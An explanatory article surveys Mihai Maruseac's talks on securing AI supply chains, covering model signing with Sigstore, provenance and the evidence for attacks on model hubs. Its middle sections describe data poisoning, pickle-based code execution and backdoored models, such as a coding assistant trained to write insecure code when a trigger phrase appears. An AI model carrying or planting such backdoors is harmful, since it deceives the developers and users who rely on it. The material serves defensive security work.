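# Mihai Maruseac's talks and podcast interviews on securing AI supply chains

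## Who is Mihai Maruseac, and where has he spoken about AI supply chains?

Mihai Maruseac is a security engineer who specialises in the AI supply chain, which is everything that goes into an AI application before it runs, including datasets, code, earlier models, training jobs and the sites that distribute the result. He leads the AI/ML working group of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), a Linux Foundation body where engineers from many companies develop shared security tools. He has spoken publicly about machine learning security since at least 2022. Since 2023, he has mainly argued that AI models need the protections software packages already have, above all a cryptographic signature from whoever made the model and a record of how they made it.

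Maruseac began in privacy research, with a doctorate at the University of Massachusetts Boston on differential privacy, a technique that adds random noise to a computation so that the result discloses very little about any one person in the data. He then worked at a startup that built the technique into machine learning algorithms and is now part of the data company Snowflake, according to the speaker biography printed with Maruseac (2024), *ML Model Signing*. At Google he created the security team for TensorFlow, the company's open source framework for building and running models, and for a time also led the open source TensorFlow team, according to his profile on the Scientific Python forum (username mihaimaruseac). By October 2023 he had moved to the Google Open Source Security Team, where he worked on supply chain security for machine learning and helped maintain GUAC, a tool that joins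 supply chain records into a searchable graph. He was still at Google in September 2025, when he spoke in OpenSSF's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* (2025). By May 2026, when he sat on a panel at Open Source Summit (2026), he was a member of technical staff at OpenAI, working on privacy and security.

### Models, hubs, hashes and signatures

In July 2026, on the OpenSSF podcast *What's in the SOSS?*, Maruseac said that people now download AI models from model hubs much as they download packages from the Python Package Index (PyPI), and that they run the same risk of malware. A package is a bundle of someone else's code, and few programmers read it or check who uploaded it before installing it. If an attacker has put malware in the package, it runs on the programmer's own machine. A model hub is a site, such as Hugging Face or Google's Kaggle, where anyone can publish a model for others to use.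 In the abstract of a 2024 talk at SOSS Community Day Europe, an OpenSSF conference, Maruseac put the number of models freely available on such sites at over 600,000.

The user receives a directory of files. Most of its size comes from the weights, the numbers that the model learned in training, which publishers often split across several large files. The smaller files can include a configuration that describes the layers of the network, a vocabulary for turning text into numbers, and a page of documentation known as a model card. Maruseac wrote in the same abstract that these directories often run to several hundred gigabytes or more, in formats that exist only in machine learning. That is true of the largest models, but a great many on the hubs are far smaller. He wrote that existing signing tools do not suit models mainly because a model has many files and the tools were designed to sign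 a single file.

Maruseac's case depends heavily on one difference between models and PyPI packages, which is that nobody can read billions of weights the way someone who distrusts a package can read its source code. In the 2026 interview he said that a user finds out whether a model is malicious only by running it, and that nobody would bother to check files this large anyway. He was talking about the weights, and the statement is too strong for models in general, because some model files also contain ordinary program code that a scanner can examine in advance. Where inspection fails, a user can still ask where the files came from and whether anybody has altered them since.

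A hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file, helps with the second of these. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing even one weight gives a different one. The producer computes the hash when training ends, and the user computes it again after downloading the model. If the two match, the user has the file that the producer hashed. This check works only if the user has the producer's original hash, and an attacker who can replace a model on a hub may also be able to replace the hash shown beside it.

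A signature closes that gap by proving cryptographically that the holder of a particular key or identity vouched for a particular hash. The producer signs with a secret that nobody else has, and anyone can check the signature against public information. An attacker who swaps the files can compute a new hash but cannot put the producer's signature on it. Model signing covers the hashes of all the files in the directory at once. Maruseac and his colleagues have written open source software for this, and they recommend a method that uses Sigstore. Sigstore is a free service that signs with a login identity and a short-lived key, then records each signature in a public log.

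Users also need a model's provenance, the record of what it was made from, how and by whom, because even a valid signature doesn't show what went into the model. Maruseac explained this need in an earlier episode of the same podcast, OpenSSF's *What's in the SOSS?* (September 2024). He said developers seldom put a model into an application straight from the first training job. They fine-tune it, which means training it further on narrower data, or combine it with other models. They may also quantize it, storing its numbers at lower precision to save space, or convert it to another file format. Suppose a company downloads a chatbot that a hobbyist made by quantizing somebody else's fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama. The signature on the download identifies the hobbyist, but the company would need provenance to trace the chatbot back to the fine-tuner, the fine-tuner's dataset and Meta's original.

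In that interview, Maruseac presented signing and provenance as two uses of one mechanism, because both have to identify a model by its hash. Users can check a signed hash to detect tampering between training and use, and investigators can use a chain of recorded hashes to trace a model back through each transformation to the data behind it.

### OpenSSF and CoSAI

In nearly everything he says about AI supply chains, Maruseac mentions OpenSSF, whose AI/ML working group he led in 2024 with Jay White of Microsoft, and the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry alliance with a workstream on the subject. The OpenSSF episode of September 2024 was about how the two organisations would divide the work. Maruseac described only the OpenSSF group's share, saying it was building the technical parts, a way to sign models and a way to register a model's supply chain.

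The third guest, David LaBianca, described CoSAI's share of the work. He was a security engineering director at Google and sat with White on CoSAI's governing board. He saw CoSAI as the "glue" between specialist groups, which would show a chief technology officer how to use their results together. It would also work out what buyers want a provenance record to contain beyond the technical minimum, such as the regions for which the training data was allowed. The two bodies' work overlapped from the start. LaBianca traced CoSAI's interest in supply chains to conversations with Maruseac and White, among others, and Maruseac later took part in CoSAI's supply chain workstream. By July 2026, Maruseac was describing a redesign of the signature file as a collaboration between the two bodies.

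### The appearances

Organisers' pages and published episodes confirm fifteen appearances by Maruseac between June 2022 and July 2026. The first was an openSUSE keynote, *Enhancing TensorFlow Security* (2022), on protecting TensorFlow's own code. The first of these appearances to cover packaging and signing models was *Secure packaging for AI models*, at PackagingCon sixteen months later. The programme lists his co-speaker only as "Laurent", from the same Google team. This is most likely Laurent Simon, who co-wrote *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) with him.

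Three of the fifteen are repeats. Maruseac gave "ML Model Signing" in Vienna in September 2024 and again three weeks later at the Transparency.dev Summit, with a nearly identical abstract that replaced "provenance" with "transparency". He gave *Taming the Wild West of ML* (Maruseac, 2025), a talk on signing models at Kaggle, at DevConf.CZ and twelve days later at OpenSSF's conference in Denver, as OpenSSF's *Google Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore* (2025) confirms. In Denver he also gave a fifteen-minute talk with Eoin Wickens of the AI security company HiddenLayer, and he reused their abstract (Maruseac and Wickens, 2025) in *From Model to Trust* (Maruseac, 2025) for the SciPy conference in July. A claim that appears in both abstracts of a pair counts only once as evidence of what he thinks.

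At SigstoreCon (2024), held alongside the large cloud computing conference KubeCon, Maruseac's co-speaker was Parth Patel, a GUAC maintainer and co-founder of Kusari. The session in UC OSPO Network's *Open Source Software Security in AI* (2025) introduced the first stable release of the signing software, which Google's team had developed with NVIDIA and HiddenLayer.

| Date | Event | Title or subject | With | What survives |
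|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June 2022 | openSUSE Conference | Enhancing TensorFlow Security | – | Short abstract |
| 27 October 2023 | PackagingCon | Secure packaging for AI models | "Laurent", Google | Abstract |
| 10 September 2024 | OpenSSF podcast, episode 14 | CoSAI, OpenSSF and secure AI | David LaBianca, Jay White | Transcript |
| 19 September 2024 | SOSS Community Day Europe, Vienna | We Know Security but How Do We Secure GenAI End-to-End? | – | Abstract, event recordings |
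| 19 September 2024 | SOSS Community Day Europe, Vienna | ML Model Signing | – | Abstract, event recordings |
| 11 October 2024 | Transparency.dev Summit | ML Model Signing | – | Abstract |
| 12 November 2024 | SigstoreCon, Salt Lake City | Papers, Please | Parth Patel | Abstract, event recordings |
| 24 April 2025 | UC OPEN | Open Source Software Security in AI | – | Abstract |
| 14 June 2025 | DevConf.CZ | Taming the Wild West of ML | – | Abstract |
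| 26 June 2025 | OpenSSF Community Day North America, Denver | Taming the Wild West of ML | – | Recording, case study with two quotations |
| 26 June 2025 | OpenSSF Community Day North America, Denver | From Model to Trust | Eoin Wickens | Abstract |
| 11 July 2025 | SciPy | From Model to Trust | – | Abstract |
| 24 September 2025 | OpenSSF Tech Talk | Securing the AI Lifecycle | Marcela Melara, Sarah Evans, Christopher Robinson | Recording, slides |
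| 18 May 2026 | Open Source Summit North America, Minneapolis | Panel on the OpenSSF AI/ML working group | Marcela Melara, Jay White; moderator Christopher Robinson | Abstract |
| 14 July 2026 | OpenSSF podcast, episode 65 | Interview on model signing | Host Yesenia Yser | Transcript |

The best evidence for Maruseac's views is the two podcast transcripts, which record his own answers to questions, twenty-two months apart. The later one is much more useful. In 2024 he was one of three guests and gave only two substantial answers on the technical work. In 2026 he was the only guest, and talked for most of twenty minutes about tampering, signature formats, adoption by the hubs and his plans for the next version. The 2024 transcript also contains errors. It has "safe tensile formats" where Maruseac evidently said safetensors, a file format for weights, and it credits White with an answer in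 which the speaker, plainly LaBianca, refers to "Jay" in the third person. These errors don't obscure Maruseac's meaning, but they are a reason not to rely on the exact wording of a phrase.

Abstracts are weaker evidence because a speaker writes them before the talk, partly to win a place on the programme. The clearest case is the abstract for "We Know Security but How Do We Secure GenAI End-to-End?", a twenty-minute talk, in the programme of SOSS Community Day Europe (2024). Maruseac promised to present "every possible step" in training models securely, from data ingestion to quantization, and then to cover the security of outputs and deployments. The abstract is good evidence of what he thought the subject included, but not of what the audience heard. OpenSSF's *Recap on SOSS Community Day EU* (2024) confirms that he gave both of his Vienna talks, but its few lines on each add almost nothing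 to the abstracts. The sentence on "Papers, Please" by Ramaswami (2024), in *SigstoreCon 2024*, likewise confirms the talk but adds little to its abstract.

Seven of the fifteen appearances were at OpenSSF's own events or on its podcast, which raises a question about their independence, because OpenSSF hosts the working group that Maruseac leads and the signing project that he promotes. Omkhar Arasaratnam, who hosted the 2024 episode, was OpenSSF's general manager at the time. The interviewers in both episodes asked Maruseac to explain the work, but neither pressed him on whether signing would have stopped a particular attack or how many users verify what they download. The interviews are therefore reliable evidence of what he believes and intends, but much weaker evidence that he is right. His factual claims about attacks and adoption need support from other sources.

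The record is thinnest for the earliest talks. The 2022 keynote has a three-sentence abstract, and the conference page has no video. The 2023 talk has a fuller abstract, in which Maruseac and his co-speaker set out a plan for signing models and recording their provenance, but there is no transcript to show how they defended it or what the audience asked. His earliest transcribed answers date from September 2024, when the working group already had functioning signing code. Any account of how he moved from securing a framework to signing models must therefore rely on the abstracts for the first two years.

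## Which attacks does he warn about, and what is the evidence for them?

Maruseac's earliest warning, in his June 2022 keynote at the openSUSE conference, was about bugs in the framework that trains and runs a model. In the abstract he named two techniques that his team applied to TensorFlow, fuzzing and code transformations. Fuzzing means running code on huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs to find the ones that make it crash. A code transformation is usually an automatic rewrite that replaces an unsafe pattern wherever it occurs, though he gives no examples in the abstract.

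TensorFlow needs fuzzing because its calculations run in C++, which does not stop a program from reading or writing outside the memory it has reserved. Users write Python, but the developers wrote the underlying routines, called kernels, in C++ for speed. An attacker who can trigger a memory error may be able to crash the program, or read or corrupt data in its memory. In *IvySyn*, Christou, Jin and colleagues counted more than 280 CVE numbers (entries in the public catalogue of known security flaws) for memory-safety flaws in TensorFlow in 2021 and 2022.

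Their own fuzzer, also called IvySyn, finds such flaws by running the framework's test suite. When a test reaches a kernel, the fuzzer calls that kernel repeatedly with altered inputs. After a crash, it writes a short Python program that causes the same crash through the framework's public functions, which proves that someone could reach the flaw from outside. In one case, it passed a huge negative index to the kernel that measures the edit distance between sequences, and the kernel wrote to an invalid address. The tool helped the developers of TensorFlow and PyTorch, another widely used framework, fix 61 previously unknown vulnerabilities. *ConFL* (2023) reports another fuzzer's discovery of 84 in TensorFlow, three of them critical and thirteen of high severity. Some of these may be among the 280.

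The bugs were real and numerous, but they don't show that anyone used them in an attack. Christou and colleagues called the flaws potentially exploitable but did not try to build complete attacks on real applications. The number of CVEs also rises when more people look for them, and both groups built their fuzzers to find this kind of flaw.

### From the framework to the downloaded model

A bug of this kind is a vulnerability, usually an unintentional flaw. By his PackagingCon talk in October 2023, Maruseac had turned to attacks, in which someone deliberately alters software before it reaches the user. In the talk's abstract, he and his co-speaker argued that the defences of ordinary software would carry over to AI, because training a model resembles building a program.

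Google drew the same analogy on its security blog that month. In ordinary software, the build turns source code into an installable package, and the dependencies are the outside components that go into it. Google treated training as the build and the training data as a dependency, so the finished model is the package. Every question a careful user asks about a package then has a counterpart for models, including who published the model, what went into it, and whether somebody could have interfered during training or swapped the files afterwards.

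The analogy with software helps identify where an attacker could interfere, but it is less useful for judging how a defender would notice. *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024), a Google white paper that Maruseac co-wrote, points out that programmers keep code under version control and often review each change, whereas datasets can change without a new version number and are too big for people to review reliably. Many software builds follow a script on a hosted system, so another person can repeat them, but training is often a series of improvised steps across several systems, and engineers can feed new data or code into a running job. Training is also expensive, so a company that suspects its model has been tampered with cannot cheaply retrain it and compare.

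In the PackagingCon abstract, the speakers also state that supply chain attacks were growing by more than 700% a year, but they give no source. The number most likely comes from Sonatype, a company that sells supply chain security products. Sonatype (2022) announced an average 700% jump in attacks on open source repositories over three years, and illustrated it with the number of packages that its own product had flagged as malicious. Those were ordinary software packages, so the figure is not evidence about attacks on AI models.

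Even for packages, the abstract's "YoY" is probably a large overstatement. VentureBeat gave the full report's figure as 742%, and described it once as the increase over three years and once as the average increase per year. A rise of 742% over three years means that attacks roughly doubled each year, while 742% a year means that they grew more than eightfold each year. In its announcement, Sonatype counted nearly 95,000 malicious packages in three years, with more than 55,000 of them, or about 58%, in the last year. That share would be 57% if the number had doubled each year, and almost 90% if it had grown eightfold. VentureBeat also reported a rise of 633% for the latest year alone, which doesn't fit these counts, so Sonatype may have measured several different things.

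### The pipeline diagram

In 2024 and 2025, Maruseac relied on a single diagram of what can go wrong when making a model. It appears in the white paper, and he showed it twice in his part of the September 2025 OpenSSF Tech Talk. He began that talk with an xkcd cartoon relabelled to show "all super awesome & cool AI projects" resting on AI supply chain security.

The diagram follows one model from its ingredients to the application that uses it. It shows two separate data risks. Data poisoning means somebody corrupts the data before or while the trainer collects it. Use of bad training data is broader and includes honest mistakes, such as a bug in a program that labels the examples. Source tampering is a malicious change to the code that defines the model. Model poisoning means a developer fine-tunes a pretrained model that is already corrupt, and the new model can inherit the damage.

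One item on this longer list, a vulnerability that enters through the framework, was the concern of his 2022 keynote. Chaudhuri and colleagues explained that a flaw in the framework can affect every model it produces, for instance if the code that saves or quantizes a model also changes its weights. Two other items occur after training. They are the compromise of model storage, where an attacker replaces the files on a hub, and the use of a bad model, where a developer deploys something other than the model they meant to. The last item, exploiting a model's wrong predictions, is not strictly a supply chain attack because it targets the running application.

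Google (2025) used the diagram in its announcement of the signing software and added that different teams, and often different companies, train the foundation model, fine-tune it and build it into an application. Each handover through a hub gives an outsider or an insider another chance to tamper with the model.

A diagram like this shows what could happen, but not how often it does. The best source on frequency is the position paper that Maruseac and five co-authors presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in July 2025.

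### What had already happened by 2025

Meiklejohn and colleagues took a standard list of threats to the software supply chain and looked for the counterpart of each in openly available models. In their conference slides, they noted that researchers had already studied poisoned training data extensively, and they wanted to draw attention to the rest of the chain. Their examples vary greatly in strength.

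| Point of attack | What the paper cites | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Researchers showed that they could poison datasets and so corrupt the resulting models | Research demonstrations |
| Framework | Attacks on PyTorch and TensorFlow, through their dependencies or their automated build systems | Demonstrated attacks |
| Training process | ByteDance fired an intern for interfering with training, according to reports in October 2024 | One real incident |
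| Publisher's account | Researchers found 1,681 leaked access tokens for Hugging Face | An opportunity, with no misuse cited |
| Model hub | A hub or a malicious insider could replace a model; attacks on services that convert models to safer formats | No case cited of a hub replacing a model |
| User's choice of model | Impostor publishers, over a hundred instances of malware on Hugging Face, and models that researchers built to spread misinformation | Real malware and impostors; the misinformation models were demonstrations |

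The evidence is strongest for the attack in the last row, which requires no break-in. Anyone can publish a malicious model under a plausible name and wait for people to download it. The threat most like ordinary tampering is replacing a model that an honest publisher has already put on a hub. The paper's evidence for this threat is mainly an argument that it would be easy.

Meiklejohn and colleagues anticipated the objections that open models have more urgent problems, that remedies would be premature while the tools keep changing, and that they would be too expensive. They answered the objection about cost with measurements, and the one about changing tools by suggesting that hubs adopt the remedies before the frameworks do. Their only answer on urgency was the catalogue of attacks, which makes a good case for protecting users from malware and impostors now, but a weaker one for addressing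 the other threats.

They propose that publishers sign their models and that trainers commit to their training data by publishing a short fingerprint of the whole dataset, which the trainers cannot change later without being detected. The trainer assigns each item a random-looking position in a tree of hashes, and the hash at the top is the fingerprint. If a newspaper asks whether the trainer used one of its articles, the trainer proves where the article would sit in the tree and whether it is there. The newspaper learns nothing about the other data. In the paper's tests, committing to 100 million items took 96 seconds, and each proof took tens of microseconds.

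Meiklejohn and colleagues acknowledge that this method doesn't stop a trainer from committing to a clean list and then training on something else. To rule that out, the trainer would have to prove how the training ran. Cryptographic methods for doing so without revealing the data had not yet scaled to large models. The alternative is special hardware that certifies what ran on it. The tree also uses exact hashes, so a copy of the article with one word changed would count as a different item.

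### The examples of 2026

On the OpenSSF podcast in July 2026, Maruseac listed three ways a user might end up with a malicious model. An insider could tamper with it during training, an insider could tamper with it at the hub, or someone could download a model and re-upload it under their own name. He said there were examples of all three and described two.

One of his warnings was that several publishers offer Llama models on Hugging Face, but only one of them is Meta. He described the others as security researchers who want to prove that a familiar name is not enough. That can't be true of all of them, because many people publish honest fine-tuned or quantized versions, a practice he had described on the same podcast in 2024. The ICML paper supports the narrower claim that impostors exist. It cites a report of accounts posing as reputable organisations or passing off their uploads as well-known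 models such as Llama. However, it calls these people attackers and does not say that they were researchers making a point.

His other example was of interns who sabotaged fellow interns' training jobs. They corrupted a checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved partway through training, so that when the job restarted from it, the model came out less accurate. He named no company, but he very probably meant the ByteDance case, since it is the only compromised training process that his own paper documents. The paper confirms only that ByteDance reportedly fired one intern for interfering with training. The checkpoint and the rivalry between interns rest on Maruseac's word. If his account is right, the harm was wasted work and a worse model, which is quite different from the malware he had just been discussing.

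Maruseac gave no example of tampering at the hub, and the known break-ins do not supply one. Gülen (2024), in *It's official, HuggingFace was hacked*, reported that intruders got into Spaces, where Hugging Face users share demonstration apps, in 2024 and may have reached members' authentication secrets. A thief might use such secrets to alter a model, but stealing them does not itself alter one. In July 2026, two days after the podcast appeared, the company disclosed a second intrusion, which involved models from OpenAI, Maruseac's employer, according to Fortune (2026). Hugging Face's early statement, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), reported no evidence of tampering with public models. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* cautions that the company's later findings cover only the systems and logs it examined. Still, nobody has shown that either break-in changed a hosted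 model, so his remark about hub-side examples remains unsupported.

### Can anyone inspect a model for malice?

All of these warnings depend on the claim that a user cannot identify a malicious model by inspecting it, and that claim has grown stronger over the years. In its 2023 post, Google called inspection "insufficient" and compared it to reverse engineering a program to look for malware, which is hard but which specialists do. In the 2024 white paper, Maruseac and his co-authors wrote that reverse engineering is feasible for ordinary programs but that models are opaque. By April 2025, Google was calling models "an uninspectable collection of weights". Maruseac was equally absolute in 2026, when he said that only running a malicious model would expose it.

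Whether he is right depends on what makes the model malicious. One possibility is ordinary program code, which some model files contain. Many publishers have saved models with pickle, Python's built-in way of storing objects. A pickle file is in effect a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, and those instructions can call other functions, so loading the file can run an attacker's code. A scanner can read the instructions without loading the file, list the functions they would call, and flag the model if any would open a network connection or start another program. Ordinary antivirus software often misses malicious models, according to Meiklejohn and colleagues, so the scanner has to understand the file format. A clever attacker may still get past it.

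In its written summary of the 2026 episode, OpenSSF confuses this code with the weights, which it describes as impossible to inspect because "malicious code only exposes itself upon execution". The weights are numbers and contain no code. Chaudhuri and colleagues distinguished between the two. They advised against pickle and recommended safetensors, which stores the weights without executable code. They also warned that some formats that store a model's structure with its weights can contain code too.

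The other kind is harmful behaviour that the model has learned, and his warnings about it are much better supported. For example, someone could train a coding assistant to write insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears in the request. This is a backdoor, and the phrase is its trigger. No single line in the file contains the backdoor, because the behaviour is spread over the same billions of numbers that make the assistant useful. Converting the model to safetensors would therefore leave the backdoor intact.

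His statement is too optimistic about backdoors, however, because running the model may not expose them either. Chaudhuri and colleagues wrote that people can observe a model on only a small fraction of all possible inputs. If one request in a million contained the trigger, a tester who tried ten thousand random requests would have about a 1% chance of hitting it, and an attacker can choose a much rarer phrase. In architectural backdoors, which Google mentioned in 2025, the attacker puts the trigger into the layout of the network's calculations and can leave the weights unchanged. An expert could in principle find the trigger by reading the layout, though some file formats make that difficult.

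Maruseac also didn't discuss automated analysis of the weights in the interview. The white paper claimed that no human could analyse so many numbers, but that doesn't mean a program couldn't. Researchers build detectors that search a model's weights or internal activity for traces of a backdoor. Such a tool would make his argument unnecessary only if it could also show that a model has no backdoor, and a detector that finds the backdoors it was designed for can't rule out one of a new design. Until a detector can do that, his argument holds, even if "uninspectable" is too strong a word.

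## How does the model signing he presents work, and what does a signature prove?

Maruseac and his colleagues wrote a new tool for signing models, although programmers were signing software long before anyone shared models. A model is seldom a single file, so in the abstract of his October 2024 talk at the Transparency.dev Summit, Maruseac promised a way to sign "an arbitrary collection of files". Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) points out that if each file were signed separately, somebody could combine the configuration of one version with the weights of another, and every signature would still be valid.

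The other obvious solution, packing everything into one archive and signing that, forces a user who needs only part of the model to download and check all of it. Users commonly need only part, according to Maruseac's slides for the September 2025 OpenSSF Tech Talk. Hubs often store the same model in several formats when the user needs just one, and companies train and run large models across many machines, each of which may hold only a part.

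Large models are also slow to sign and verify, because a program has to read every byte of a file to hash it, and the computer has to read the file again to run the model. A model with 70 billion weights, each stored in two bytes, takes up 140 GB. If the disk delivers 2 GB per second, the extra read takes 70 seconds. For a one-terabyte model, it takes more than eight minutes. The delay adds up for a company that starts new copies of the model all day and checks each one, though a publisher who signs each release once will hardly notice it.

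The developers reduced the computing time by letting the program split large files into pieces (1 GB by default) and hash them separately. That doesn't help when the disk is the bottleneck, as in this example. At the same Tech Talk, Marcela Melara of Intel presented early work on moving the hashing to the graphics processors that run the model. Since the weights have to be loaded onto those processors anyway, this could in principle avoid the second read.

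### From a folder of files to one signature

Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025), in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, introduced a command-line program and a Python library that sign models of any size or format. The program works in five steps:

1. It computes a hash of every file in the model's folder.
2. It lists the path and hash of each file in a manifest.
3. It puts the manifest into an in-toto statement, a standard layout for claims about software, with a label for the kind of claim.
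4. It signs the statement and places statement and signature together in one envelope.
5. It adds whatever a user will need to check the signature, such as a certificate, and saves everything as a small separate file.

*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that publishers don't have to alter or repackage the model, because the signature is in a separate file. To verify a model, the user's program first checks the signature on the manifest. It then hashes the downloaded files and compares the hashes with those in the manifest.

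Suppose a publisher signs a model that consists of a configuration file and three files of weights, and an attacker later alters the second weight file on the hub. With invented hashes, shortened to four characters, the user's program would find this:

| File | Hash in the signed manifest | Hash of the downloaded file |
|---|---|---|
| config.json | 3fa1 | 3fa1 |
| weights-1 | 82c7 | 82c7 |
| weights-2 | d05e | 6b19 |
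| weights-3 | f4a8 | f4a8 |

The signature is still valid, because the attacker hasn't touched the manifest, but the second weight file doesn't match its hash in the manifest, so verification fails. If the attacker changes the manifest to list 6b19, the signature no longer matches the manifest. The attacker could instead sign the new manifest in their own name. Then all the hashes match and the signature is valid, and only the signer's name is wrong. This is why users who verify a Sigstore signature have to tell the program whose signature they expect.

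Since each file has its own hash, a user could check only the files they need, which Maruseac's slides list as a feature. The command-line program is stricter by default. When Red Hat's engineers signed one of IBM's Granite models and then deleted its configuration file, verification failed. Version 1.1 added an option to ignore files in the folder that the publisher never signed. This is convenient for stray notes but risky if the application might load one of the ignored files, because an attacker could add a malicious file and the check would still pass.

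### Signing with a login instead of a stored key

In conventional signing, the publisher may have to protect a private key for years. Anyone who steals the key can sign as the publisher, who must then get every user to stop trusting that key. On the OpenSSF podcast in July 2026, Maruseac gave this as his reason for recommending Sigstore, which lets signers avoid maintaining a key and dealing with leaks.

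According to Meiklejohn and colleagues, Sigstore's creators built it in response to the 2020 supply chain attack on the software company SolarWinds. They adapted an approach from the web, where public logs list the certificates that identify websites, so that a site's owner can spot one that an authority should not have issued.

To sign a model with Sigstore, a developer logs in through Google, GitHub or Microsoft, or an automated training job presents its own identity. The signing program generates a new pair of keys, and Sigstore's certificate authority issues a certificate, valid for about ten minutes, that ties the public key to that identity. The program signs the manifest and discards the private key. The signature and certificate go into a public log where entries can be added but not changed. A user can check the signature years later because the log shows that the publisher signed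 while the certificate was valid.

The log lets a company discover that a malicious employee has published a model under its signature, but only if somebody checks the log, and by then users may have downloaded the model. Maruseac's 2025 claim that monitoring the log would keep an employee from doing this is therefore too strong. The documentation for Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) advises signers to watch the log for their own identity and adds that a tool for this is still in development.

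Relying on Sigstore also means relying on its code. *No, not RSA-2048*, published by the security company Chainguard on 3 December 2026, disclosed a flaw that would have let someone with a single stolen login token sign in the victim's name indefinitely. Sigstore accepted a degenerate public key for which one fixed signature is valid for every message, so a timestamp from the ten-minute window could also be used for files that the attacker made much later. Chainguard reported the flaw on 22 November, and Sigstore's maintainers released fixes for the Go, Rust and Python versions the same day. The model signing tool depends on the Python version, so people who verify models with it need the update.

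Maruseac called support for conventional keys and certificates a stopgap. Some companies don't have Sigstore, and others want to add models to a signing system they already run. Version 1.1 also lets publishers sign with hardware devices, such as USB security keys, or with a private copy of Sigstore. All these methods produce the same type of signature file.

### Early signatures and a broken release

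Before version 1.0, the developers tested several layouts for the in-toto statement to see which suited different model sizes. They kept one for the release on 4 April 2025. Maruseac said in 2026 that some early adopters were already using one of the test layouts by then, and that the release caused compatibility problems for them. NVIDIA was probably among them, since it began signing models in March 2025.

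Version 1.0.1 restored the ability to verify the old signatures, reproducing even the test version's bugs, according to the notes in Sigstore's *Releases*. It also fixed a more serious fault, in which the 1.0 command-line program could report that verification had passed and return a success code even though verification had failed. An automated system that relied on that code would have accepted a tampered model.

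In June 2025 the group published the signature format as a separate specification, OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). Maruseac later said it was meant to keep future versions compatible with earlier ones and to let people write their own signing tools in other languages. For example, developers who ship models in Docker containers may prefer Go, and those who need high performance may prefer C++ or Rust.

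The latest known release is 1.1.1, from 10 October 2025. In July 2026 Maruseac said 1.2 would come "soon" and version 2 had to wait for a new format that holds several signed claims in one file. Neither version seems to have appeared by early December. The package page for 1.1.1 still labels the software alpha, although the developers called 1.0 their first stable release.

### Who signs, and who checks?

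Maruseac named two adopters in the 2026 interview. He said that every model released on NVIDIA's hub since April was signed, evidently meaning April 2025. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* largely confirms this and puts the start a month earlier, but the commitment covers the models that NVIDIA itself publishes in its NGC Catalog, including its copy of Meta's Llama 3.1. NVIDIA signs just before publication, so the signature on that copy proves that NVIDIA released the files, not that they match what Meta trained.

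NVIDIA, the most prominent adopter, also signs with its own certificate instead of Sigstore, the method Maruseac recommends. He wanted to offer this flexibility, but it means that these signatures don't appear in Sigstore's public log. NVIDIA tells users to download the certificate from the same NGC service as the model. An attacker who controlled that service could replace both without the user noticing, unless the user had kept an earlier copy of the certificate or obtained it elsewhere.

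The evidence for Kaggle is weaker. Maruseac said that Kaggle's upload library signs a model during upload and that Kaggle's servers verify it. He spoke in the present tense, but OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a "prototyped implementation" and an experiment, and his partners at HiddenLayer wrote in 2025 that Google was prototyping it. Kaggle's *Changelog* shows that the developers added signing to the library on 31 January 2025, made it optional two weeks later because of a dependency problem, and later had to repair it after the changes in version 1.0. This confirms that the code existed, but not that Kaggle signs most uploads.

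Other companies have adopted the tool cautiously. IBM signs its Granite models, but IBM's *Signature verification* calls this an experimental feature that may change in incompatible ways. Red Hat's *Release Notes* list model signing and verification as a Technology Preview. NVIDIA uses the OMS format beyond models, for folders of instructions and scripts that extend what an AI agent can do, according to NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills*. This supports Maruseac's claim that the method needs hardly any change to cover other files, since it treats a model simply as a folder.

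A signature offers no protection until someone checks it, and there appear to be no public figures on how many users do. NVIDIA's software for running models, NIM, automatically compares checksums, which are hashes that reveal a damaged download. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* describes checking the signature as a separate procedure. The user has to find the model's version in a configuration file, download the model, its signature and the certificate, and run the verification program. Few people are likely to do this for every model.

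In *Signing is for the bad days*, Nesbitt (2026) suggested why people don't see the point of signing. He writes about package managers and had recently argued with several people who thought hashes were enough. He conceded that a signature adds almost nothing visible on an ordinary day. Its value appears only when somebody breaks into a build server or swaps a file, and a program refuses to install the result.

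A program can refuse to load a model with an invalid signature only if someone has built in the check. Maruseac hopes that frameworks such as PyTorch and JAX will eventually verify a model before loading it and stop if the signature fails, though in 2026 he spoke of this only as a possible future. He also asked for volunteers to add verification to tools like Ollama, which download a model the first time a user runs a script that needs it. These additions would probably matter more than further work on the signature format, because they would protect people who never think about signatures.

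Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* describes an add-on for Kubernetes, a system that runs applications across many machines. The add-on automatically verifies a model before the application starts and blocks the application if verification fails. Its developers call it alpha software. Someone still has to label each application that needs the check and enter the exact identity of the expected signer.

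Maruseac's advice on when to verify a model has become less demanding. In the 2025 case study, he recommended verifying a model every time someone uses it. A year later, he accepted that some users would verify it once, right after downloading it, and then keep it in storage that nobody can alter. This avoids repeating the 70-second read, but the protection depends on the storage being unalterable.

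### What a valid signature leaves open

In the abstract of his June 2025 DevConf.CZ talk, Maruseac predicted that widespread signing would prevent "a significant number" of supply chain incidents. Signing would expose the replacement of a signed model on a hub if users checked the signature. But the best-documented attacks are malicious uploads by impostors, who can also sign a model and produce a valid signature under their own name.

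Users therefore need to know which name to expect. To verify a Granite model, they have to enter the email address Granite.Preview@ibm.com and the web address of IBM's login service, both of which IBM publishes in its documentation. Copying these from the page where they found the model would be unsafe, because an impostor could have put their own details there.

For users who won't check signatures themselves, Maruseac proposes a verified badge. The hub checks the signature when the publisher uploads the model and displays the result. In the Kaggle design, the hub also controls which accounts may sign for an organisation such as Meta. This could stop an impostor from signing as Meta, but users who rely on the badge have to trust the hub. An insider there could replace a model and leave the badge in place, and only users who checked the signature themselves would notice.

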